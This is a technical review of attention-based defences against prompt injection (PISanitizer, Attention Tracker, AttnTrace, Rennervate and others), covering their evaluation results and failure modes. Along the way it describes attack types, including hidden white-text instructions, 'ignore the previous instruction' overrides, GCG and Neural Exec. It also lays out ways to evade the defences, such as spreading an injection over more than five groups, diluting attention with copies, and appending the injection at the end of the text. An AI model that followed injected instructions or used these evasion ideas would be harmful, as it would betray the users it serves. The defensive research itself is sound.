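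Such losses seem to be uncommon on the short benchmarks that Geng and colleagues tested. Without an attack, utility with PISanitizer stayed at 0.92 on SQuAD v2 (questions about Wikipedia paragraphs) and 0.90 on Dolly (everyday tasks), and went from 0.39 to 0.38 on AlpacaFarm (general instructions). The most likely explanation is that much of the model's attention goes to the words around the context, so c is well below 1. A typical SQuAD paragraph also has more than 100 words, so the results are weaker evidence for texts of 50 tokens, such as a text message or a short tool result.

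Under attack, PISanitizer reduced the attack success rate to zero on all three datasets, but utility recovered only to 0.86 on SQuAD v2 and 0.84 on Dolly. On the long HotpotQA documents, it returned to 0.59, the same as without an attack. Some of the shortfall may come from harmless words deleted along with the injected instruction. In a single paragraph, the sentence with the answer is always close to the injection, so an imprecise deletion boundary does more damage.

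Geng and colleagues found no sign that a fixed threshold fails in the opposite direction on very long texts, where attention to an injected instruction could become too diluted to reach 0.01. The ASR after sanitization was 0.01 for contexts of up to 4,000 words, 0.02 for 4,000 to 8,000 words, and 0.01 for more than 8,000 words. Without a defence it was about 0.66 in all three groups. The attention to an instruction that the model is following apparently doesn't shrink in proportion to the length of the text.

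This also makes it difficult to replace θ with a multiple of the even share. Five times the even share would be 0.1 for a text of 50 tokens, which is high enough to miss some attacks, and 0.0005 for 10,000 tokens, which ordinary words would often exceed. A defender who handles both lengths would do better to choose separate thresholds from clean examples of each. The default procedure adjusts only the smoothing window. In their PIArena comparison, Geng and colleagues ran every defence at its default settings, so PISanitizer used θ = 0.01 for both single paragraphs and long reports.

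### At most five groups

Each pass deletes at most one group, so five passes can't delete more than five. If an attacker puts six injected instructions in a document, far enough apart to form six groups, at least one remains. Geng and colleagues tested repeated instructions, but with only three copies, which is within the limit.

Harmless text can use up passes as well. A news page might contain requests to accept cookies, subscribe, share the article, log in and download an app. If each of these gets more attention than the injected instruction, PISanitizer uses its passes to delete all five and leaves the attack in place. A mild instruction might survive this way, but a forceful one is unlikely to, because the sanitizing model would probably attend to it first.

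A long injected text can also split into several groups. If an attacker puts a paragraph of explanation between two commands, the attention weights may peak in two places more than 10 tokens apart. Two passes can remove both commands, but the explanation stays in the context.

Allowing more passes would raise the limit, and clean documents would seldom need them. The procedure continues until a pass finds nothing to delete, so a clean document normally takes one pass and a document with one injected instruction takes at least two. The timings fit this pattern. Across the six long-context datasets, PISanitizer raised the average time for a complete answer from 9.55 to 10.14 seconds without an attack, and from 10.05 to 12.03 seconds under the combined attack. Part of the increase under attack may come from the backend model, which has to write a proper answer when the attack fails.

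For short texts, however, extra passes are risky, because every deletion leaves fewer tokens to share the attention. Suppose a text of 60 tokens receives half of a layer's attention. If the attention is spread evenly, each token receives about 0.008, which is below the threshold. If PISanitizer deletes 20 tokens and the other 40 still receive half the attention, each receives 0.0125. Ordinary words then pass the threshold, and each further deletion raises the scores of the words that remain. The limit of five passes doesn't prevent this, since five groups could cover most of a short text. A cap on the fraction of the text that PISanitizer may delete would address the problem more directly, but an attacker could exploit it by writing an instruction that takes up most of the document.

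## Does a high attention weight show influence?

PISanitizer works only if, when the sanitizing model follows an instruction in the context, the first output token gives high attention weights to that instruction's tokens and low weights to the rest of the context. If the instruction's weights are too low, the attack stays in the text, and if the other tokens' weights are too high, the defence deletes harmless words.

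Geng and colleagues acknowledge that PISanitizer would become less effective if a model could follow an instruction without attending to it. They think an attacker would find this hard to achieve, because a token that receives no attention can't influence the output. They also argue that harmless text that matters for the user's task should get no special attention, because the sanitization instruction has nothing to do with that task.

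A token's attention weight may not show its influence, although both arguments assume it does. A token may receive a high weight but contribute little to the output, or affect the output indirectly through other tokens despite its low weight.

### Weight and contribution

A head multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results, so a token's contribution depends on both. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position i as

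yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ),

where αᵢⱼ is the weight on token j and f(xⱼ) is that token's value after the head's final matrix multiplication. The size of token j's contribution is αᵢⱼ times the length of f(xⱼ).

Suppose one token has an attention weight of 0.6 and a transformed value of length 0.1, so it adds a vector of length 0.06. A second token has a sixth of the weight, 0.1, but its transformed value has length 2, so it adds a vector of length 0.2, which is more than three times as long.

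Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia extracts through BERT, an early Transformer from Google. Within a head, the length of f(x) typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times its average. Differences of that size can't reverse a tenfold difference in weight, so the weight was a fair guide to influence for most pairs of tokens.

Kobayashi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between a token's attention weight in BERT and the length of its value vector. This correlation is 0 when the two are unrelated and −1 when they run in exactly opposite orders. It was −0.69 for the marker that separates passages, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Separators had large weights but small values, so they added little. Common words also had smaller values, but their weights were not smaller, so the weight overstates what a word like "the" contributes.

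An injected instruction consists mostly of ordinary words, so PISanitizer probably avoids the worst of these errors. But BERT is much smaller than Llama-3.1-8B and reads text in both directions, so the figures may not apply to Llama. A defender could use the length of αf(x) instead of α as the raw signal, though this would take some extra computation. It still wouldn't measure the effect on the output, because contributions from different tokens can point in opposite directions and cancel.

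### Influence through other tokens

After the first layer, the vector at each position contains information from earlier tokens as well as from the token at that position. A token that attends to this position in a later layer receives all of this information, so the weight on a position is not the same as the weight on the word originally there.

A small example model has two layers, one head per layer and three positions. A is a word in an injected instruction, B is the full stop after it, and O produces the output. In layer 1, B gives a weight of 0.8 to A and 0.2 to itself, while O attends only to itself. In layer 2, O gives 0.5 to B, 0.5 to itself and nothing to A. O never attends to A, but it receives information from A through B.

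*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout, a way to trace such paths. To account for the residual connection, which adds each position's previous vector to the result of the attention step, rollout halves every weight and then adds 0.5 to the weight that each position gives itself. It then multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) works through this last step for two layers.

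| Source | Layer 2 × layer 1 | Share of O's final vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 × 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.25 × 0.60 | 0.15 |
| O | 0.75 × 1.00 | 0.75 |

By this estimate, A supplies a tenth of the vector that determines the output. PISanitizer would score A at 0 and B at 0.5.

A token can't influence the output if no later token attends to it in any layer, because only attention moves information between tokens. But PISanitizer reads only the attention weights from the output token. A token with a low weight there can still influence the output indirectly, if a token in between attends to it and the output token attends to that one in a later layer.

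The position the weights come from also matters, because weights read at position n + 1 did not affect the choice of the first output token, although they may resemble the weights that did.

In practice, the token that carries the information is often close to its source. In the example, PISanitizer would delete a group of tokens around B, probably including A, which is next to B. Something similar seems to happen with facts. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internals, models process a fact in early layers at the position of its subject, and attention later transfers the result to the final token.

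A carrier farther from the injected instruction would be a problem. The sanitization prompt ends with a few fixed words after the context. These words can attend to the injected instruction, and the output token can attend to them, but they have no score because they aren't part of the context. They don't seem to absorb much of the signal, though, since the second sanitization instruction drops most of them and worked about as well as the default.

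Switching to rollout would take a lot of computing resources, because it needs the full tables of weights between all pairs of tokens in every layer. Attention flow, Abnar and Zuidema's other method, would take even more, because its computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling a document's length multiplies the computation by 16.

Rollout is also only an approximation. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) notes that rollout does not exactly track the model's hidden vectors, which also pass through normalization steps and feed-forward networks. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) compares several ways of scoring tokens with the results of direct interventions. Rollout did worse on all three measures than a version that also took the values into account.

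### Attention sinks

Some tokens receive a lot of attention whatever the text is about. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines these attention sinks as tokens that receive disproportionate attention but carry little information. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head.

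The attention sink is usually the first token. In Llama and other widely used models, this token often has the highest weight in 98% of heads. This doesn't directly harm PISanitizer, which doesn't score the first token because it comes before the context. The sink probably helps explain why the context receives well under 100% of the attention.

Sinks inside the context are more dangerous. Su and colleagues list delimiters and words with little meaning among these sinks. If one scored above 0.01, PISanitizer could delete it and its neighbours from a clean document, and taking the maximum over layers makes this more likely.

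The risk depends on the sanitizing model. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched 11 model families for sinks that arise in the middle layers. These sinks can appear at any position, usually on uninformative tokens, and last for 2 to 22 layers. The researchers found them in several generations of Qwen models, including Qwen3, but not in Llama-3.1. Their test texts were long mathematical reasoning traces, so the sinks may be more or less common in web pages and reports.

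Llama-3.1-8B may therefore have been a lucky choice of sanitizing model, and a defender who replaces it with a Qwen model should first check the scores on clean text. Wong and colleagues count a token as a sink if the cosine similarity between its hidden vector and the first token's is above 0.95, meaning that the two vectors point in almost the same direction. A defender could use the same check to exclude sinks from the scoring.

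With Llama-3.1-8B, attention sinks seem to cause few mistaken deletions. Geng and colleagues found that PISanitizer deleted an average of 0.81 tokens from clean contexts thousands of tokens long.

A model can depend on a sink that carries little information. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many of the heads that attend mainly to the first token are redundant, but that removing the token can badly degrade a model trained to rely on it. This token would therefore count as influential in a deletion test, even though it holds no information about the text.

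### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were already debating whether attention weights show influence before today's LLMs. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained text classifiers and question-answering models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads the text word by word in both directions. They then removed each word separately, measured how much the prediction changed, and compared these changes with the attention weights.

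The two rankings agreed only weakly. Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Average τ ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across datasets and classes. It was about 0.375 higher on average for simpler models that encoded each word separately. A likely reason is that a recurrent network blends each word with its neighbours before passing it to the attention layer.

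Jain and Wallace also searched for different weights that would produce the same prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new weights highlighted "was", but the model's output stayed at 0.01. They argued that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so it is misleading to explain the prediction by highlighting the words with high weights.

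Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that weights show the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, ignoring any mixing before that point. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classification changed. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen weight.

For Serrano and Smith's main type of model, neither change affected the decision in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset. When only one change affected it, that change was usually the removal of the highest weight. They then removed vectors in order of weight until the decision changed. This often took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking the vectors by gradients often took even fewer. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

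They attribute part of the result to redundancy. A question about sport may reveal its topic in several sentences, so removing one doesn't change the classification. But if a model names the wrong dataset because of a single injected sentence in white text, removing that sentence should change the answer. Redundancy therefore makes classifying documents a harder test of attention than finding an injection, unless the attacker repeats the instruction.

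Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one.

"Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether a model's attention weights contain useful information by giving them to a much simpler network that saw each word in isolation. When identifying diabetes from hospital records, this network had an F1 score of 0.75 with the original model's weights, 0.70 with weights it learned itself and 0.40 with equal weights. The paper also trained a second model to make similar predictions with different attention weights. These gave the simple network a score of only 0.50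 on diabetes, but they worked as well as the original weights on a similar task about anaemia.

Researchers had noticed that BERT gave separator tokens large attention weights, but that changing these weights hardly affected its predictions. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues offered an explanation. Each attention weight multiplies a value vector, and the separators' value vectors are small, so a separator can have a large weight and still add little to the output.

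The argument about alternative weights has little bearing on PISanitizer, which reads the model's own weights and never replaces them. The weak correlations are more worrying, but Kendall's τ compares the rankings of all the words. In a long document, removing any one word usually changes almost nothing, so the ranking of most words is largely noise. A ranking can therefore have a low τ and still put the few words that matter at the top. The early experiments also used small models with one or two attention layers, so they are weak evidence about an LLM with 1,024 heads.

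### Causal tests on language models

Newer studies usually define a token as influential if deleting or blocking it changes the output. Blocking leaves the token in the text but stops other positions from attending to it. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) blocks tokens by setting the chosen attention weights to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first token changes the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

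Blocking a token only at the output position tests its direct influence. In the two-layer example, blocking A this way would not change the output, because O doesn't attend to A. Deleting a token cuts every path, but it also shifts the positions of later tokens and may leave a broken sentence.

These tests take a lot of compute, since each one requires a pass through the model. Components can also interact, so a complete account would need to test every combination. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) puts this at 2ⁿ passes for n components, which is more than a million for 20 tokens.

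Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tried to predict the results of deletion from attention weights. To judge a method, they deleted the k passages with the highest scores and measured

log P(Y | X) − log P(Y | X without those passages),

where X is the input and Y the model's original response. A good method finds passages whose removal makes Y much less likely. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random deletions.

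Averaging the attention weights over all heads and layers sometimes gave quite inaccurate estimates of influence, and earlier tests had found that attention works well for some models and badly for others. Averaging can fail because different heads attend to different words. In one example, a small Microsoft model had to find the length of an American football kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended to the three distances in the text, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to words that seemed unrelated.

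Their method, AT2, therefore gives each head its own coefficient:

score of a passage = Σₗ Σₕ θ(l, h) a(l, h),

where a(l, h) is the total weight that head h in layer l gives to the passage, averaged over the response. AT2 learns the coefficients θ(l, h) from random deletions on training examples. After that, it needs no deletions for new texts. It performed about as well as methods that run many deletions for every text, and it was several times cheaper.

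*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reads images. It uses a separate average for each of 1,152 heads to predict the effect of blocking part of an image. Attention weights therefore contain information about influence, but the weights from some heads contain much more of it than others.

PISanitizer makes only limited use of these differences because it averages over the heads within each layer, which requires no training. The detector in Zhong and colleagues' Rennervate instead learns from labelled attacks which heads to rely on.

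Two experiments from 2026 count against the idea that more attention means more influence. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased the attention that small models gave to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24%. This had no effect on GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and seemed to harm a 3-billion-parameter one. The effects on a fourth model were mixed and roughly cancelled out.

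Inserting commas at clause boundaries, however, did help the models predict words 40 to 80 tokens later. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of the information in their hidden vectors, not the amount of attention they receive. But they changed every head in the same way and confirmed the increase only for nearby tokens. They also forced the models to attend to particular tokens, whereas PISanitizer only observes where a model attends by itself.

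In the other experiment, from *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a model was told not to use a particular word but sometimes used it anyway. In the range where most failures occurred, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The model therefore attended to the instruction about equally whether or not it obeyed.

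This raises a doubt about PISanitizer, because Geng and colleagues expect a more effective instruction to attract more attention and so be easier to delete. If attention mainly shows that the model has detected an instruction, a more persuasive instruction may not attract more of it. However, the averages could hide a few heads whose attention does differ between instructions the model follows and those it ignores. A defender can also accept some unnecessary deletion, since removing an attack that the backend model would have ignored usually does little harm.

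Long outputs add a complication, because part of a response can depend on what the model has already written. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces these dependencies. It tests its scores by removing prompt sentences in score order and measuring how quickly the original output becomes less likely. On two question-answering datasets, the graphs beat the five direct methods they were built from in all 40 comparisons. PISanitizer avoids the problem by stopping after one token, so an instruction has no earlier output to act through.

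### What the defence needs from the weights

PISanitizer only needs the highest score in the injected text to be above the threshold and the scores of harmless groups to be below it. It doesn't have to explain the model's output or rank all the tokens correctly. If injected tokens score between 0.02 and 0.06 and clean ones below 0.008, any threshold between 0.008 and 0.02 separates them, even if the order within each set is wrong. Attention can therefore be useful here even if it is a side effect of following an instruction.

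PISanitizer separates injected tokens from other tokens well but imperfectly. Averaged over six datasets and six fixed attacks, it deleted 90% of the injected tokens, and 80% of the tokens it deleted were injected. These figures describe the whole procedure, including smoothing and grouping, so the raw scores may separate the tokens less well.

Other results suggest that the weights respond specifically to instructions, not to everything an attacker adds. In one test, Geng and colleagues injected instructions together with data for the model to work on, and PISanitizer removed the instructions but left some of the data. The experiment with different prompts also supports this. Giving the sanitizing model the user's question made PISanitizer delete text that the answer needed. The documents were the same, so the change in task must have changed which tokens drew attention.

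The fall in ASR comes from a causal test, which compares the backend model's behaviour with and without the deleted text. Deleting text at random would not reduce the combined attack's ASR on HotpotQA from 66% to 1%. If an injected instruction takes up 25 of 8,000 tokens, a random 25-token span has about a 0.6% chance of touching it. The weights must therefore have helped locate the text that made the attacks work.

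This result applies to the deleted text as a whole. It doesn't show that every deleted token mattered, that tokens with higher scores mattered more, or that the remaining tokens had no influence. It is also weak evidence about the backend model's own attention, since the weights came from a different model in many of the tests. For example, the attack on GPT-4.1 failed after Llama had cleaned the code, which shows that the attack depended on the deleted text, but not that GPT-4.1 attended to that text the same way Llama did.

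In the naive attack on code, PISanitizer deleted only 53% of the injected tokens on average, but the ASR still fell from 0.33 to 0.04. These averages are consistent with at least two explanations. Deleting part of an instruction may have been enough to disable it, or PISanitizer may have missed mainly instructions the model would have ignored anyway. The second explanation would support the link between attention and whether the model follows an instruction.

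Comparing defences by ASR alone is also unfair, because a sanitizer that deletes more text has more chances to remove the injection, even if its token scores are poor. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes a similar problem in deletion tests, where methods for scoring tokens can look better or worse simply because they keep different amounts of text. It corrects for this by making every method keep the same expected amount. A fair comparison of sanitizers would fix the number of deleted tokens or at least report utility beside the ASR.

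A more direct test would use the sanitizing model itself. A researcher could split each document into sentences, block all later positions from attending to one sentence at a time, and measure how much less likely the first output token becomes. Comparing these changes with the sentences' scores would reveal any sentence that influences the model but receives little attention from the output token. Geng and colleagues did not run this test. A document with 300 sentences would need about 300 passes, which is too slow for everyday use but practical for a few hundred documents when a defender is choosing a sanitizing model.

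## Other defences that read attention

PISanitizer deletes injected tokens by applying a fixed rule to attention weights, so it needs no training examples. Attention Tracker uses attention weights to flag a whole input, and AttnTrace uses them to trace a suspicious output back to the passages that led to it. Rennervate deletes injected tokens, as PISanitizer does, but finds them by running a trained detector on the weights.

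### Attention Tracker

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) measures how much attention the last token of the prompt gives to the user's instruction. Certain heads attend strongly to that instruction when the data is clean, but much of their attention moves to an injected instruction when the data contains one. The paper calls this the distraction effect. Attacks that succeeded more often left less attention on the user's instruction, which fits the expectation behind PISanitizer that a more effective injection is easier to spot.

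To find the heads that show this effect, the defender needs only 30 random sentences, which GPT-4 can write. The model receives each sentence with an instruction to say a random word. It also receives an attacked copy, which ends with an order to ignore the previous instruction and say something else. For each head, the defender computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total weight on the user's instruction, and keeps the head if

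μ(clean) − kσ(clean) > μ(attacked) + kσ(attacked),

with k = 4. Suppose a head's mean weight is 0.50 on clean inputs and 0.10 on attacked ones, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.03. The two sides are then 0.34 and 0.22, so the defender keeps the head. If the first standard deviation were 0.08, the left side would be 0.18 and the head would drop out.

The focus score is the average attention weight that the remaining heads place on the user's instruction. Attention Tracker flags an input if this score is below a threshold. The backend model already computes these weights when it answers the user, so the check adds very little computation.

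Hung and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, Attention Tracker scored 0.99 to 1.00 on the short texts of Liu and colleagues' benchmark, and 0.97 to 0.99 on a collection of injections from the company deepset.

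With k = 4, the rule keeps three of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, or about 0.3%. These three gave an AUROC of 0.986 on the deepset collection, compared with 0.821 for all heads together. PISanitizer averages over every head in a layer, so selecting heads might improve its scores too, although it measures attention to the context rather than to the user's instruction.

### Why the alarm fails on other texts

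A high AUROC shows that a detector scores attacked and clean inputs differently, but using the detector also requires a threshold that suits the application. Chen, Yin and colleagues (*Beyond Over-Refusal*, 2026) ran Attention Tracker with Qwen3-4B on the same benchmark of short texts. Attention Tracker missed no attacks but flagged 38.57% of the clean inputs. Their own detector, AEGIS, which uses the model's hidden vectors instead of its attention weights, flagged about 3%.

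Attention Tracker has more trouble with long texts. It flagged every clean long document in the PISanitizer tests, and average utility with it was only 0.15 in PIArena. Hung and colleagues had found that the focus score falls only slightly as the data gets longer, but even a small fall can push a clean document below a threshold set on short examples.

Wang and colleagues found a much lower false alarm rate on long documents, with Attention Tracker flagging 13% of clean ones. They used questions from MuSiQue, whose contexts average about 11,000 words, and set the threshold using examples of their plainest attack. Attention Tracker caught every combined and context-ignoring attack but missed 64% of the plain injections, for which its AUROC was 0.70. The choice of threshold probably explains much of the difference from the PISanitizer tests. But no threshold would work well for the plain injections,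 because their scores overlap too much with those of clean documents.

Attention Tracker also does poorly on agents. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents read injected instructions in the results of their tool calls. The average AUROC over five models was 0.57, barely better than guessing. Choosing the attention heads using training examples from AgentDojo raised it only to 0.62.

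Attention Tracker's rule for choosing heads seems to be part of the problem. It keeps only heads whose attention to the user's instruction drops during an attack. In Qwen2-1.5B on AgentDojo, this excludes the 41.7% of heads where that attention rose.

Kawasaki and Lee also found a bug in the original code that misplaced the boundary between the instruction and the data for some models. They fixed it before running their tests, so it doesn't explain the poor results on AgentDojo.

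### Newer alarms from 2026

Kawasaki and Lee propose a replacement, AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each its own coefficient. For each head, f is the attention on the user's instruction as a share of the attention on the instruction and data together. Leaving out a small term that keeps the denominator away from zero, the head's coefficient is

w = (mean f, attacked − mean f, clean) / (variance of f, attacked + variance of f, clean),

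and the input's score is the sum of w × f over all heads. A head counts for more if its attention differs clearly between attacked and clean inputs, whether it rises or falls.

When Kawasaki and Lee trained AttnDA on AgentDojo, its average AUROC on that benchmark was 0.94. The AUROC fell to 0.62 when they trained it on the synthetic sentences from Attention Tracker, and to between 0.62 and 0.65 when they trained it on other benchmarks. These numbers are rough because they had only 51 AgentDojo samples for training and testing together. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that protecting an agent requires labelled examples from that agent's own tools.

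A more flexible detector can transfer even worse. Kawasaki and Lee tried a version for Qwen2-1.5B that also models how the heads vary together. When trained on AgentDojo, it had an AUROC of 0.92 on that benchmark, compared with 0.88 for the simpler version. On InjecAgent, another agent benchmark, its AUROC was 0.41, compared with 0.84 for the simpler version.

Attention weights transferred better than hidden vectors in these tests. Averaged over all pairs in which the training and test benchmarks differed, AttnDA had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.58 for a classifier that read the last layer's hidden vector. A likely reason is that hidden vectors contain more detail about the words of each text, which a classifier can learn by mistake.

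*Spectral Guardrails* (2026) treats the tokens as points in a network and the attention weights as links between them. It measures the network's algebraic connectivity, a number that falls to zero when a network splits into separate parts, and proves that a successful injection must make this number collapse. The tests cover seven models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. The proof concerns injections that draw the model away from its instructions, so it may not apply to those that only add something to the user's task. Building the network also requires the attention weights between all pairs of tokens, which take up a lot of memory for long documents.

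All these alarms judge the input as a whole, so they don't show which text to delete.

### AttnTrace

AttnTrace starts from an output and looks for the passages that produced it. Wang and colleagues split the context into passages of 100 words and compute each token's average attention weight over all heads, layers and output tokens. They score each passage by averaging its five highest token weights. They ignore the other tokens because attention within a passage is concentrated on a few tokens, often full stops, which may hold information from the whole sentence.

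Wang and colleagues repeat this on 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the passages, and average the results. This helps when the attacker has inserted several copies of an instruction, because the copies split the model's attention. If m tokens have identical keys, a head gives them identical weights, so none can exceed 1/m. With ten copies, matching tokens could get at most 0.1 each. Wang and colleagues prove a similar limit for keys that are close but not identical. A random selection usually leaves out some of the copies, so the remaining ones get more attention.

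The same effect could weaken PISanitizer's scores, depending on how attention is distributed over the heads. Suppose a token scores 0.03 because one of a layer's 32 heads gives it a weight of 0.96 and the others give it zero. With five identical copies, each would get a weight of about 0.2 from that head and score 0.006, below the deletion threshold of 0.01. If all 32 heads gave the token a weight of 0.03 instead, five copies would score about 0.027 each, and PISanitizer would still find them.

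AttnTrace ranks passages accurately. When each MuSiQue document contained five copies of an instruction, 99% of AttnTrace's top five passages contained injected text, compared with 77% for plain averaging and 87% for AT2, which learns a coefficient for each head. AttnTrace took 21.7 seconds per document, about ten times as long as plain averaging. TracLLM, which measures how deleting passages changes the output, reached 94% and took over 400 seconds.

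Wang and colleagues also tested a real case similar to the paper with the white sentence. They had GPT-4o-mini review an 18,350-word research paper with a hidden instruction to write a positive review, and the model strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace, using Llama-3.1-8B, ranked the passages in 36 seconds and put the one with the hidden instruction first.

### Why AttnTrace needs a separate alarm

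AttnTrace always returns its highest-scoring passages, even when the output is an honest answer to the user's question. In that case the passages are likely to be the ones that support the answer. Something else, such as a user complaint, a fact-checking system or a detector, must therefore identify the output as malicious before any passage is deleted.

Geng and colleagues describe using a detector to check the context first and AttnTrace to find the text to remove. With DataSentinel as the detector, utility on HotpotQA without an attack fell to 0.40, from 0.59 with no defence. DataSentinel flagged every long document in their tests, so AttnTrace probably removed passages that the answers needed.

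The opposite order looks better. Wang and colleagues used AttnTrace to pick three passages, then ran DataSentinel on only those. On MuSiQue, this lowered DataSentinel's false alarm rate from 100% to 6%. DataSentinel then missed 0% to 21% of successful attacks, depending on the attack type. Attention Tracker also improved, missing 21% of the plain injections instead of 64%.

In both orders, the backend model has to respond to the injected text before AttnTrace can run, so an application would need to hold back the answer, or stop an agent from acting, until the check finished.

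### How Rennervate finds injected tokens

Zhong and colleagues built Rennervate to delete injected text without a separate detection step. It reads the backend model's attention while the model responds to the user's request. Text that helps answer the request therefore also attracts attention, so Rennervate learns from labelled examples to distinguish it from injected instructions.

For each token in the data, Rennervate collects the attention weights from up to 32 output tokens. For Llama 3, this gives up to 32,768 numbers per data token, compared with 1,024 for PISanitizer. Rennervate then uses two pooling steps to reduce how many numbers it has for each token.

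The first step combines the output tokens. A small network gives each output token j an importance pⱼ, with all the importances adding up to 1. If xⱼ is the attention weight from output token j in a particular head, the step computes

mean = Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ and standard deviation = √(Σⱼ pⱼ(xⱼ − mean)²).

The standard deviation distinguishes steady attention from brief attention. Suppose four output tokens are equally important. A data token that gets 0.02 attention from each has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0. A data token that gets 0.08 from one output token and none from the others has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 0.035. The second step combines the heads in the same way, so the detector can give more weight to heads that respond to injections and less to the rest.

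The result passes through two residual blocks, which are small network layers that add their output to their input. The detector then produces one score for "injected" and another for "clean". It has 500,000 to 800,000 parameters, about one ten-thousandth as many as the model it protects. Each backend model needs its own detector because models differ in how many heads they have and what those heads do.

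A mean filter then averages each token's scores with those of its two neighbours on either side, and Rennervate labels the token according to the higher average. If more than five tokens in a row are labelled "injected", it reports an attack. The sanitizer deletes the tokens labelled "injected".

A developer who rebuilds Rennervate should watch for two details in the printed algorithm. It deletes tokens labelled as injected even when no run of them is long enough to trigger the alarm, so a document it reports as clean could still lose a few words. It also updates the longest run only when it reaches a token labelled "clean", so it never counts an injection that continues to the last token. Attackers often add text at the end, so a rebuilt version should check the run length once more after the final token.

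### The training examples

The training data has to mark which tokens are injected, so Zhong and colleagues made a dataset called FIPI, with 10,000 clean examples and 100,000 attacked ones. They started from an existing collection of user instructions and matching texts, covering 300 kinds of task, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite duplicates.

They wrote 100 simple questions to use as injected instructions, each with a single correct answer, such as what the first month of the year is. If "January" appears in the response, the attack has probably worked. They left out examples whose original text contained the answer. They wrapped the questions in the naive, escape-character, context-ignoring and fake-completion attacks, or in pairs of the last three, and inserted them at random positions. They set aside 5,000 clean and 5,000 attacked examples for testing and trained on the other 100,000.

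The questions make success easy to check, but they are all short and direct, quite unlike a paragraph of plausible workplace instructions that an attacker might write.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The table shows how well Rennervate detected attacks in the FIPI test set, and the attack success rate (ASR) on 1,000 of the attacked examples.

| Backend model | Detection accuracy | ASR, no defence | ASR, Rennervate |
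|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 99.05% | 85.9% | 0.1% |
| Dolly-7B | 97.88% | 72.1% | 0.0% |
| Falcon-7B | 99.58% | 84.9% | 0.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 99.43% | 67.1% | 0.2% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.37% | 60.8% | 0.2% |

For comparison, Attention Tracker detected attacks on LLaMA3 with 83.23% accuracy. Asking GPT-3.5 to find and remove the injected text still let 9.3% of attacks on LLaMA3 succeed. Rennervate also preserved most of the utility. A judge preferred responses to the sanitized texts over responses to the clean originals 43.6% to 46.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss.

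One of Rennervate's misses suggests that its attention signal depends on whether the model follows the injected instruction. A question about the country known for its pyramids was injected into a news report about a bridge, and the detector labelled only two of the question's words. The model ignored the question and answered the user normally, so the miss did no harm.

These tests use the same kinds of task and attack as the training data. Zhong and colleagues also tested Rennervate on pairs of tasks from five other datasets. In one pair, the user asks whether two sentences mean the same thing and the injection asks for the sentiment of a review. With LLaMA3, detection accuracy on that pair was 80.2%. Rennervate missed 35.3% of the attacks and reduced the ASR only from 88.2% to 23.9%. With Falcon, accuracy on another pair was 82.2%, mainly because Rennervate flagged 21.5% of the clean texts.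 Accuracy was above 93% in the other 23 combinations of model and task pair, although Rennervate often left behind some of the data that came with the injected task.

Rennervate transferred well to attacks that use optimized text. On LLaMA2, it reduced GCG's attack success rate from at least 94% to between 0% and 7% across five datasets. It stopped every injection from Neural Exec, a method that learns trigger phrases to place around an instruction, and most of the attacks that Zhong and colleagues tailored to it.

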